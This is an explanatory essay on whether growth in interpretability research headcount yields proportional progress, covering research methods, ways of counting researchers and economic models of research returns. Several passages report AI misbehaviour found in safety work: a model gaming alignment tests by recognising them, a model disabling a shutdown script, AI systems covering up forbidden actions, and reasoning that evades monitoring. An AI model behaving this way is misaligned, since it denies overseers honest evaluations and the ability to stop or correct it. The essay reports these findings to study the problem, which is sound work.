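# Whether More Interpretability Researchers Means More Interpretability Progress

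## What would it mean for more researchers to bring more progress?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a model's behaviour by studying its internal computations. The field exists because developers don't write those computations by hand. They choose the data and training procedure for a neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and training then sets the network's parameters, often billions of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers decide how a model learns but not what it learns. Even an engineer with access to every parameter may not know why the model gave a particular answer.

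Researchers were asking what neural networks learn as early as the 1980s, but for a long time the work was scattered and mostly manual. In the mid-2010s, they inspected individual neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks or line length. Groups in language processing and computer vision asked similar questions but did not see themselves as one field. Many of them later adopted the name "mechanistic interpretability" for work on the networks' internal mechanisms. Interpretability has since grown from a handful of people to hundreds, many of whom hope that understanding AI systems will make those systems safer.

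It is hard to say whether several times as many researchers will understand several times as much, partly because "more researchers" and "more progress" can each mean quite different things.

### What interpretability researchers do

A language model turns each piece of text it receives into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. They can record or overwrite any of them, which is more access than neuroscientists have to a living brain.

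*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) compares the usual way of studying a network to reverse-engineering an engine. Researchers take the network apart into simpler pieces, form a hypothesis about what each piece does, and test it. If the test fails, either the hypothesis was wrong or they divided the network in the wrong places, and they return to an earlier step.

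*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, contains a good small example. Researchers gave Claude a line of verse ending in "grab it", and the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Patterns for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", were active inside the model before it had written the first word of the second line. This contradicted the researchers' guess that the model wrote word by word and looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

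To check whether this was a coincidence, the researchers subtracted the "rabbit" pattern from the model's activity, and the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they added the pattern for "green" at the same point, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. They concluded that the model picks its ending in advance and writes towards it, which is the opposite of what they had set out to show.

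Anthropic also reported that even on short prompts, the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of tens of words. This is the simplest argument for a bigger field, because if progress is limited by the hours of skilled attention available, more researchers should get more done.

In interpretability research, a **feature** is a pattern in a model's internal activity that represents something a person can recognise, such as rabbits or the state of Texas. Researchers look for patterns spread over many neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

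A **circuit** is a set of connected model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, when Claude is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activates features for Dallas being in Texas and then connects them to features for Austin being the capital of Texas. When Anthropic researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

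A **sparse autoencoder** is a small network trained to split a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. Training rewards it for rebuilding the original activity accurately and penalises it for using many features. The features have no names, so a person or, increasingly, another language model has to look at the texts that activate each one most strongly and work out what they have in common.

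A **probe** is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to detect a property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A successful probe shows that the information is present in that activity, but not that the model uses it.

**Steering** means changing a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its internal activity. To steer a model towards refusing requests, a researcher can average its activity over requests it refuses, subtract the average over similar requests it accepts, and add a multiple of the difference while the model runs. If refusals become more common, the direction causally influences refusal, but Barez and colleagues caution that this falls well short of explaining how the model determines whether to refuse.

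Projects differ widely in what they require. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) is the work of one person on a small, old model that anyone can download. The researcher replaced the activity of each attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text), one at a time, with activity from a different input, and measured how much the model's preference for the correct verb form changed. In a second experiment, the researcher disabled every head outside the proposed circuit to test how well the circuit worked alone. A person with a modest computer can attempt this. The rhyme experiment needed access to a commercial model's internals, which Anthropic does not release to the public.

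### What should count as a researcher

**Headcount**, the most obvious measure of a field's size, is the number of people working in it, whatever their experience or hours. It is a rough measure because many of them spend most of their time on other things. A professor teaches, an engineer at an AI company divides the year between research and product work, and a student may join for a single summer.

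Most national statistical offices handle this problem by following the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international handbook for counting research staff. It recommends collecting a second number, the **full-time equivalent** (FTE), which is the time a person actually spends on research divided by the conventional full-time working hours for the same period. A group's FTE is the sum of its members' FTEs.

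Suppose an interpretability group has four members. The first works on research full time all year, which counts as 1 full-time equivalent (FTE). The second has a full-time job but spends 30% of it on research, which counts as 0.3. The third works on research full time but stays only six months, which counts as 0.5. The fourth has a 40% contract, spends 60% of that time on research, and stays for half the year, which counts as 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12. The group has four researchers but only 1.92 FTE, so the headcount overstates its research time by about a factor of two.

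The way researchers are counted can change the total a lot for a young field with many students and short fellowships. The OECD allows three versions of headcount: the people present on a given date, the average over the year, or everyone who took part at any point in the year. A programme that trains fifty people every summer adds fifty to the third version but none to a count taken on 31 December. Someone with posts at both a university and a company can appear twice in a headcount, which then measures jobs rather than people. No one can count as more than one FTE, however many hours they work. People who spend less than a tenth of their year on research, about twenty working days, should normally be left out of both headcount and FTE totals.

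Even official statisticians don't apply all this uniformly. Eurostat (2026), the EU's statistical office, notes that some countries include external staff in their headcounts and others don't. Interpretability has no statistical office, so anyone comparing two estimates of its size should first check whether both measure the same thing.

FTE adjusts only for hours worked. An hour from someone who has run thirty interpretability experiments counts the same as an hour from someone installing the software for the first time. FTE also doesn't account for whether a researcher has a supervisor who can spot a bad idea in the first week, or enough computing power to run the experiment. Ideally, we would measure a group's **effective research capacity**, the amount of useful research it can do given its people, supervision, computing power, model access and AI agents.

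Two groups of five full-time researchers have the same headcount and the same FTE. If one has two experienced leaders and access to the internals of a current commercial model, while the other consists of five beginners sharing an hour a week of one professor's time, their capacities may differ several times over. Capacity has no natural unit, so people who discuss it usually use headcount or FTE instead and hope that experience, supervision and model access have grown in proportion. When they haven't, a field's headcount can double while its capacity rises by much less. Better tools could also raise capacity in a year when nobody joins.

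### Average and marginal return

Suppose ten researchers produce ten results a year, an average of one each. An eleventh joins, and the group now produces ten and a half. The **marginal return**, the extra progress that came with the eleventh researcher, is half a result a year. The average only falls to about 0.95 (10.5 divided by 11), so someone looking at output per researcher alone would think the field was doing as well as ever.

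The gap between average and marginal output persists as the group grows. If the first ten researchers produce one result each and every later one adds half a result, twenty researchers produce fifteen results. Using the average of 0.75 to predict what a twenty-first would add overestimates it by 50%. Economists who model research output often summarize this kind of diminishing return with a single number, the crowding exponent.

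The eleventh researcher may be as able as anyone else in the group, even though the marginal return is 0.5. Perhaps this person finished a whole result but needed so much help that a senior colleague finished half a result less. Or perhaps half of the newcomer's result duplicated one that a colleague was about to publish. The marginal return is the difference between what the whole group produces with the extra person and what it would have produced without them, so nobody can calculate it from that person's papers alone. It can be negative if helping the newcomer reduces the colleagues' output by more than the newcomer adds. It can also exceed the average, since someone who builds a tool that the other ten use every day may add several results without producing any of their own.

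The answer also depends on the time horizon. A beginner who slows a mentor down this year may be supervising three people in four years. A one-year measurement would include the mentor's lost time but miss most of the training's intended benefit.

The claim that more researchers bring more progress has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version requires only that total progress rise when a researcher is added, as it does in the example, from ten results to ten and a half. The strong version requires progress to grow in proportion to the number of researchers, so each newcomer must add as much as the existing members do on average, which does not happen in the example. People who argue about whether the field is "too crowded" can easily end up arguing about different claims, with one side defending the weak version and the other attacking the strong one.

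Unlike the results in the example, real results are not interchangeable. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal with it. By that standard, a paper describing one more circuit is progress only if somebody can eventually use the description. Researchers also disagree about what to aim for. Some want tools for monitoring or controlling models soon, even without a full explanation of how the models work, while others want a complete causal account. An added researcher could bring a good deal of progress toward one of these goals and almost none toward the other.

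### Who needs the answer

A funder deciding on next year's grants has to judge how much one more researcher would add. If ten researchers would produce ten results and an eleventh would add half a result, the case for funding the eleventh depends on what the same money would achieve elsewhere, including elsewhere within interpretability. If newcomers are held back by a lack of mentors or computing power, paying for those could do more than paying another salary.

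An AI company faces the same choice with its own staff. It can hire another interpretability researcher, give the existing team more processors, or move an experienced person from running experiments to supervising them. It also controls access to the internals of its own models, which an outside funder can't buy directly.

If a person choosing a career takes a job that someone else would have filled, they add nobody to the field. Their impact depends on how they compare with the runner-up and on what the runner-up does instead. The marginal return for the field is also only a rough guide to what a particular person would contribute. A field with more beginners than it can train may still badly need an engineer who can make experiments run ten times faster.

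Each additional researcher may contribute less as the field grows. One suspected reason is that experienced researchers have limited time to supervise newcomers, and a beginner without guidance may spend months on a question that an expert would have dropped in an afternoon. Newcomers who learn from the same tutorials and download the same small models may also end up doing similar projects. Computing power and model access could also be limits, because a researcher who cannot afford large experiments or see inside the most capable models may be unable to work on the most important questions.

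If an AI agent can choose, run and interpret experiments on another model's internals by itself, a field could add research capacity without adding people. Someone would still have to decide which of the agent's findings to believe.

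## How many interpretability researchers are there, and has progress kept pace?

Nobody keeps a register of interpretability researchers. The closest thing is the spreadsheet of organisations behind Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which covers all technical AI safety research, but not policy work or advocacy. In September 2025 McAleese estimated that this field had about 600 full-time equivalents, up from an estimate of about 300 in 2022. McAleese's fitted curve grows by 21% a year, which would double the field in a little under four years.

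Ten of the organisations are labelled "interpretability", and together they have 122 FTEs, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic has 40 of these, Goodfire (an interpretability start-up) 29, Transluce (a non-profit lab) 15, and David Bau's university group 12. Half of the ten have five people or fewer.

### How far to trust the figure of 122

For each organisation, McAleese looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published research, then made "an intuitive guess". This method works tolerably well for a total over seventy organisations but less well for a subfield, because each organisation gets a single label. Google DeepMind's 30 FTEs are labelled "miscellaneous", so its mechanistic interpretability team, one of the best known in the field, is not counted in the 122. Conversely, all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count towards interpretability, although some of the company's safety researchers work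 on other things.

Most academics are missing too. Only two of the ten organisations are university groups. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues has authors at the University of Edinburgh, Tel Aviv University, the Technion and Boston University, and McAleese's table lists none of those universities. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno write in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that the workshop at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 drew more than 600 people. Many of them were probably students or researchers from neighbouring fields who came for the day, so 600 isn't a headcount of the field either, but it suggests that 122 is too low.

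One commenter noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years only go up, because each update adds organisations that had already existed for some time. The commenter extrapolated from past revisions and suggested that the true 2025 total might be one and a half to two times the estimate. If the same correction applied to interpretability, the subfield would have had roughly 180 to 240 FTEs, and a larger headcount.

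The growth rate has a separate problem. McAleese had no yearly staff figures, so McAleese assumed that each organisation has been its present size since it was founded. Here is how that assumption affects the figures for the ten interpretability organisations.

| Year | Organisations that began that year (FTEs in 2025) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Anthropic (40) | 40 |
| 2022 | David Bau's group (12), Tegmark Group (5) | 57 |
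| 2023 | Timaeus (8) | 65 |
| 2024 | Goodfire (29), Transluce (15), Tilde (5), Guide Labs (4), Decode Research (2), Simplex (2) | 122 |
| 2025 | None | 122 |

In this data, the number of interpretability researchers nearly doubled in 2024. It then appears to stop growing because the list contains no interpretability organisation that began in 2025. Everyone Anthropic hired after 2021 appears in the data as if they had been there from the start.

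The same assumption inflates the early years of the whole dataset. DeepMind counts as 30 safety FTEs from 2010 onwards. The model's estimate for the whole field in 2015 is about 50 FTEs, but a commenter who was around then remembered at most 30 people, and McAleese agreed that the estimate was too high. If the early figures are too high, the true growth rate is probably above 21%. Comparing McAleese's 2022 estimate with the 2025 one gives growth of about 26% a year, though some of that increase comes from finding organisations that the first count missed.

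McAleese does not seem to have repeated the count in 2026. Increasing 122 by 21% would give about 148 for September 2026, but that estimate would have all of these faults, and the growth rate is for a larger field. It seems safer to say that interpretability had low hundreds of FTEs in 2025 and had grown severalfold since 2021.

### Papers

Papers are the easiest output to count. A database search for the phrase "mechanistic interpretability", reported in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), found 3 publications in 2022, 9 in 2023 and 23 in 2024. AI research as a whole grew far more slowly. Five leading AI conferences accepted 8,733 papers in 2022 and 14,399 in 2024, an increase of 65% (Khanbayov and Kurban, *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2026).

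Between 2022 and 2024, the number of interpretability publications in the database search grew almost eightfold, while the FTEs in the table above roughly doubled. By simple division, output per researcher seems to have almost quadrupled.

This calculation is of very little use. The counts are tiny, and they reflect the spread of the term "mechanistic interpretability" as much as growth in the research, since people who once called their work "analysis" or "probing" began to use the term. The paper counts also include work by academics, whom the FTE figures mostly leave out. Much of the research never appears in a journal or at a conference. Anthropic, for example, publishes much of its interpretability work on its own website. Barez and colleagues found this common enough to colour-code the representative citations in their overview of methods by whether the work had been formally published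 or had not gone through peer review.

Paper counts have also become harder to interpret over the past year. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) reports that the number of papers under review at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, rose 115%, from 18,791 for the 2026 conference to 40,458 for 2027. The trend from 2023 to 2026 would have predicted about 28,900. If the number of interpretability papers doubled over the same period, their share of the total would have fallen slightly. The increase in papers also doesn't mean that machine learning researchers learned twice as much in a year.

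A rising number of papers is decent evidence that more people are working on interpretability, but weak evidence of how much they have learned.

### Citations and use by other researchers

Citations show at least that someone has noticed a paper. The most thorough attempt to use them on this question is *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), which covers the years before most of the recent growth. It examines interpretability and analysis research on language, a broader category than mechanistic work.

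To see whether anyone outside the subfield used interpretability research, one study built a citation network of more than 185,000 papers. The network included all papers published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading language-processing conferences, along with the papers they cited and the papers that cited them. The study also surveyed 138 researchers and annotated 556 papers by hand, because a citation alone doesn't show whether the citing authors needed the work or mentioned it as a courtesy.

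Interpretability and analysis papers were well cited outside their own subfield, and the survey respondents said they relied on the subfield's findings and vocabulary. Many new methods built on those findings, but the most influential papers from other subfields cited them without being driven by them.

Looking at outside citations was sensible. When a subfield doubles in size, its members have twice as many colleagues to cite them, so citations within the subfield rise even if nobody outside it is interested. But growth in the wider field can inflate outside citations too. The five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied accepted 38% more papers in 2025 than in 2024, and each additional paper has a reference list that could cite interpretability work.

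Stronger evidence would be cases where an interpretability finding led someone to build a better AI system. Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford University, collected several for a meeting of interpretability researchers in August 2025. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) says that the number of success stories is "rising fast" and that the field's reputation for never improving anything is unfair.

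In one of Potts's examples, from 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to visualise what an image classifier had learned and used it to design a classifier that beat the best of its day. Another is the discovery of induction heads, components that let a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. It helped researchers improve state space models, networks that work differently from the transformers behind most chatbots. Potts also credits interpretability with better steering and improvements to vision models, and says the full list would be very long.

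These examples answer the claim that interpretability has no practical use, but they are weaker evidence that progress has kept up with headcount. The 2013 result predates the expansion, and the main paper on induction heads dates from 2022, when the field was much smaller than it is now. If anything, these results suggest that a small field did rather well. The newest researchers' work may prove just as useful, but Potts's list can't show that, because other people need time to pick up a finding and build something with it.

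Potts also defines the field very broadly, counting even informal, improvised analysis of how networks learn and behave as interpretability work. In Potts's view, all major innovations in AI come from extensive analysis of this kind. That may be a fair description of how AI improves, but it credits interpretability with work by people who wouldn't appear in any count of its researchers, such as an engineer who finds and fixes a flaw in how a model tracks word positions.

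### Practical tasks

A test is harder to dispute when it compares an interpretability method with a simpler one, such as a keyword search, on a **downstream task**. This is a job that somebody wants done, for example detecting harmful requests.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether individual neurons in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, could do jobs usually done by specially trained tools. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, the neurons did about as well as trained methods.

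Users with thousands of labelled examples should train a classifier, but a neuron that needs no training may be useful to those who face a new kind of harm and have no examples of it yet.

The result is also awkward to count as progress. For years, many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders and similar tools because they believed single neurons were too muddled to interpret. Shone and Dunlap now argue that neurons are easier to interpret than that earlier work assumed. Researchers know more than they did, but part of what they have learned is that studying single neurons, which they had mostly set aside, was a better option than it looked.

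Downstream tasks can test understanding as well as usefulness. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and then asked colleagues who did not know the goal to find it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) call this a good test of whether interpretability researchers can work out what is going on inside a model. But they caution that the investigators had a dataset that included some of the suspicious training documents, so some successful solutions amounted to an elaborate search for the right document. It isn't clear that the same approach would work on a model whose makers had not planted the goal.

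*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) partly answers that objection. Its method trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone, so the description has to contain real information. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than agents without it, and they could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

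A task of this kind can still mislead people who optimise for it too hard. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector would score highly on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that lies more carefully.

### Safety work on released models

In August 2025 Potts had no example to offer of interpretability making AI systems safer, despite defending the field on almost everything else. Potts thought that the safety gains so far had come mostly from testing models' behaviour, adjusting their training and designing the surrounding software well.

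Potts's example was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that was extremely flattering to its users. People noticed the flattery from the model's behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody found a circuit for flattery or detected the problem early by analyzing the model's internals.

A much better candidate had appeared by December of the same year. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model and measured a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour. The model had become good at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. A team led by Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, found a direction in the model's activity that tracked its awareness of being tested and subtracted it. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to roughly 8%.

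Nanda and colleagues, who work for a competitor, describe this as a case in which safety testing broke and interpretability researchers fixed it. They also note that the direction Lindsey's team subtracted might have contained something related to misalignment as well as test awareness, in which case removing it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. They doubt that this happened, but such possibilities have to be checked.

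The result required few people and a simple method, which may be its most interesting feature for the question of headcount. Lindsey's team had five people, and the direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had put far more effort into, did not beat it. However, the team had early access to the internals of an unreleased commercial model, which outside researchers could not have gotten on their own, however many there were.

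Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have since used their method in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they checked these findings with other methods. This partly meets Potts's demand, since the method was one of the field's newer inventions and Anthropic was about to sell the model.

Nobody outside the companies can work out interpretability's success rate. A company is more likely to write about an audit where interpretability caught something than about one where it found nothing, and it rarely says whether the finding changed the decision to release the model. Skilled researchers may also solve a problem without using interpretability. When Nanda and colleagues wanted to know why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, they started by reading the model's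 written reasoning. The model seemed confused about whether finishing its maths problems or accepting shutdown came first. Once they made the priority clear in the instructions, the model complied every time, and they didn't investigate further.

### Two teams change direction

People who have spent years on interpretability with large budgets and access to the strongest models are arguably best placed to judge the field's progress. Two of the most prominent industry teams have publicly explained why they changed what they work on.

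Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to try to reverse-engineer neural networks as completely as possible. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that they had moved to "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers pick a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a task on today's models that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. They were disappointed by the progress of the more ambitious work, including their own.

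Part of that disappointment was about measurement. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them largely by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activity with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but a perfect score was out of reach. The team could not say what a small improvement meant, or whether the remaining error was small enough to trust the result or use it for anything. Nanda and colleagues now think they would have learned much faster by testing the tools on practical tasks from the start.

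They also list remaining obstacles. Networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. When a researcher disables one component, others may compensate, which makes the results harder to interpret. Newer models write long chains of reasoning, call outside tools and act over many steps, and most existing techniques work poorly on all three.

Nanda and colleagues are less pessimistic than some summaries suggest. They credit the field with finding unexpected things inside models, such as planning ahead and internal representations of whether the model can recall facts about a particular person or place. They can't rule out that complete reverse-engineering would work with more time and investment, and they want it to continue as one of several approaches, but they argue that it shouldn't be the main one.

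Nanda and colleagues disagree among themselves about how much undirected, curiosity-driven work the field needs. A critic in the comments argued that the most important discoveries can't be justified in advance, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world before developing them. Nanda and colleagues accept that this might be true of breakthroughs, but they expect researchers to do plenty of curiosity-driven work anyway because researchers enjoy it.

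Anthropic's team made a similar move a year later for somewhat different reasons. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026), the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. In the year before the update, it put more of its effort into work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and into research that describes models' thinking at other levels of detail.

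Lindsey begins with the demand for interpretability. Much current safety monitoring relies on reading a model's written reasoning, and that may be getting less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, people will have to examine the activations to monitor it.

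Lindsey mentions that AI systems have also carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Someone investigating why a model did such a thing will often want to know what it was "thinking" at the time, and interpretability researchers are the natural people to ask. The team also hopes to predict how training will shape a model's alignment.

So DeepMind's team changed course partly because the old goal looked too far off, whereas Lindsey first cites the urgency of new work. A company might move its researchers to urgent work even if the long-term programme were going well. Still, both teams changed course after the field had grown several times over, and neither did so because it had finished the original job.

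That doesn't settle whether each added researcher contributed less than the one before. Steady progress can look like failure when the goal is distant. If complete understanding of a large model needs ten thousand researcher-years and researchers have put in one thousand, the field will look stuck whether returns are constant or falling.

### When the goal changes, output per researcher stops being comparable

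Suppose a team of twenty spent 2023 splitting a model's activity into features and reduced the unexplained share from 40% to 25%. In 2026 the same twenty people investigated six incidents and found the cause of four. These results don't show whether output per researcher rose or fell, because percentage points of unexplained activity can't be converted into explained incidents. People who care about the original goal will think output collapsed, while those more concerned with near-term safety will think the team is finally producing something.

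Credit is also hard to assign. Nanda and colleagues were disappointed by the ambitious work but think it produced useful tools. When a team uses one of those tools in a 2026 audit, part of the result belongs to the people who built it years earlier, possibly for another purpose. Dividing the 2026 results by the 2026 staff therefore overstates the productivity of current researchers and understates that of earlier ones.

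The definition of the field has also changed. DeepMind's team once required its work to both use a model's internals and explain its behaviour, but now either is enough. Interpretability researchers carried out the shutdown investigation without using internals, so it doesn't count as interpretability if the term means the study of internal computations. A future count of the field could include or exclude the same people doing the same work, depending on the definition used.

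The models that researchers are trying to understand keep changing. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. Researchers in 2026 may understand GPT-2, a small model from 2019, far better than researchers did in 2021, but understand a smaller share of what the best current model does than researchers in 2021 understood of the best model then. Progress per researcher would then be positive when measured on GPT-2 and negative when measured on the best model of each year.

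A fairer comparison would hold both the goal and the model fixed. Researchers could take an open-weight model with a hidden goal, withhold the documents that reveal it, and have a team of the same size look for the goal each year with the best methods available. But even if the teams got faster, that wouldn't show that the growth in headcount was responsible, because AI agents that improve every few months would by now do much of the searching.

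## What do studies of other sciences show about adding researchers?

Economists have studied the returns to research effort in farming, medicine, computer hardware and whole national economies, where output is easier to measure than in interpretability. Much of this work uses a short equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = θ · L^λ · A^φ

A is the stock of knowledge, or everything a field has found out so far, and dA/dt is the amount it adds per year. L is the number of researchers. θ (theta) is a constant for everything else that affects the speed of research. Some versions replace L with a mix of people and computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) does this for AI research.

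λ (lambda) is the **crowding exponent**. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much new knowledge per year. If λ is below 1, they produce less than twice as much, for example because two of them make the same discovery. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is positive, they make new ones easier, as when someone invents an instrument that everyone else can use. If φ is negative, the field has already made its easy discoveries and the remaining ones take more work.

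The table below shows what happens for three values of λ, with the stock of knowledge held fixed. The values are illustrative, not estimates for interpretability. The last column uses McAleese's growth rate of 21% a year for technical AI safety.

| λ | Yearly output when headcount doubles | Headcount needed to double yearly output | Years until yearly output doubles, at 21% growth in headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
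| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | 3.6 |
| 0.75 | 1.68 times | 2.5 times | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 4 times | 7.3 |

λ also gives the marginal return, because in this equation the next researcher adds λ times the current average. In the earlier example of the eleventh researcher, who added half the average, λ is about 0.5. The strong claim that progress grows in proportion to headcount requires λ to be at least 1. The weak claim that an extra researcher adds something is true for any λ above zero.

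In practice the stock of knowledge changes too. Suppose λ is 0.75 and a field doubles both its researchers and its knowledge. Yearly output grows to 2.4 times its earlier level if φ is 0.5, but only 1.2 times if φ is −0.5. Someone who sees only the 1.2 can't tell whether researchers are duplicating each other's work or the problems have become harder. The difference matters to a funder because better coordination can reduce duplicated work but can't replace the easy problems that have already been solved.

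### More researchers for the same growth

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues modeled growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Across industries, products and firms, they found that the effective number of researchers rose substantially while their productivity fell sharply.

The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the computer chip. Keeping chip density doubling at its regular pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributes less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as one did then.

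This doesn't show how much crowding there was. Suppose density doubled every two years for forty years, making it about a million times higher, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. The equation fits this steady growth equally well with no crowding (λ = 1) and a φ of about 0.79, or with heavy crowding (λ = 0.5) and a φ of about 0.90.

The 18-fold figure also depends on measuring progress in doublings. If progress were measured by the number of transistors added per square millimetre, a researcher at the end of those forty years would be adding more than 50,000 times as many as one at the start. Chip-makers have good reasons to use doublings, but it is less clear which measure interpretability researchers should use. If a team cuts the unexplained share of a model's activity from 40% to 20%, and then from 20% to 10%, it has made equal progress both times when progress is measured in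 halvings, but half as much the second time when it is measured in percentage points.

The decline in productivity may be partly due to how much newcomers have to learn. Benjamin Jones argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that as knowledge accumulates, each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything. They can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, but both reduce what one person can do alone, so they rely more on teams. In a 2005 working paper, Jones tested six predictions of the theory on data about individual inventors and found evidence consistent with all of them.

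In the equation, this burden lowers φ rather than λ. The newcomer is less productive because the field has accumulated a lot of knowledge, and would be less productive even if nobody else were working in it.

*Against the burden of knowledge*, an online essay, objects that a new discovery can make old knowledge unnecessary. To improve on Copernicus's model of the planets, astronomers had to replace its circles with ellipses, which didn't require mastering the older system of epicycles. This is a fair objection to the idea that the burden can only grow, but a field can't plan such discoveries, and most newcomers join between them.

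### How strong is crowding?

Economists have also tried to estimate λ directly. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020), a meta-analysis of the published estimates, found an average of about 0.2. At that value, doubling research inputs raises yearly output by only 15%, and doubling output would take 32 times the inputs.

That result would be bad news for anyone hoping to speed up a field by hiring, but there are reasons not to apply it directly. The underlying studies measure research inputs in different ways, and their estimates tend to be higher when the input is labour, the measure closest to headcount. Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias, so the published estimates may not represent all the results researchers obtained.

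Neves and Sequeira's earlier meta-analysis of φ, *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (2018), found an average slightly below 1. Together, the two averages suggest that crowding wastes much of a sudden increase in research staff, but that the discoveries they do make continue to help later researchers.

Economic modelers of AI often have to choose a λ without good evidence for their own case. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)* uses 0.75, following an assumption by Bloom and colleagues. *GATE (2025)*, a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses 0.4 in one step of its calculation for software and 0.14 in another. It notes that the most reliable estimates are usually of overall returns to research, which combine crowding with how quickly ideas get harder to find. Readers who see a precise-looking λ in a forecast should check whether anyone measured it.

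### Large fields and their most-cited papers

Each new researcher also writes papers that the others have to read or ignore. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied what happens to attention when a field publishes many papers. They analysed 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and the 1.8 billion citations among them. The database sorts papers into 241 subjects, and Chu and Evans measured each subject's size by the number of papers published in it in a year.

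In larger fields, the ranking of the most-cited papers changed less from year to year. Chu and Evans compared how each field's 50 most-cited papers ranked in one year and the next. The correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 if the order stayed the same, was about 0.25 for fields publishing 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for fields publishing 100,000.

Citations also became more concentrated. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of its citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%, and the less-cited half's share had fallen from 43.7% to slightly above 20%.

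Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Reviewers and readers who have too many papers to read may judge each new one by how it relates to work they already know, which pushes authors to stay close to that work. New ideas may also compete for attention so intensely that none spreads through the whole field.

In small fields, a paper that eventually joined the 0.1% most cited typically took about nine years to get there. In the largest fields it took less than a year, which is too fast for people to have found it gradually through other papers' reference lists. A good paper in a large field may therefore have little chance of becoming highly cited if it isn't noticed immediately.

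Fields also tend to grow as they age, so age might explain the pattern. Chu and Evans found that a field's size had an effect beyond that of the passage of time, and that even veteran scholars cited the famous papers more when their field was publishing more. They say they can't rule out other explanations.

The most-cited papers can also stay the same in a field that is making progress. One paper has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, though Chu and Evans concede that the field has hardly been stagnant. Researchers presumably keep citing that paper because it describes a method for measuring small quantities of protein, which they still need to do.

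### Do small teams make the bigger discoveries?

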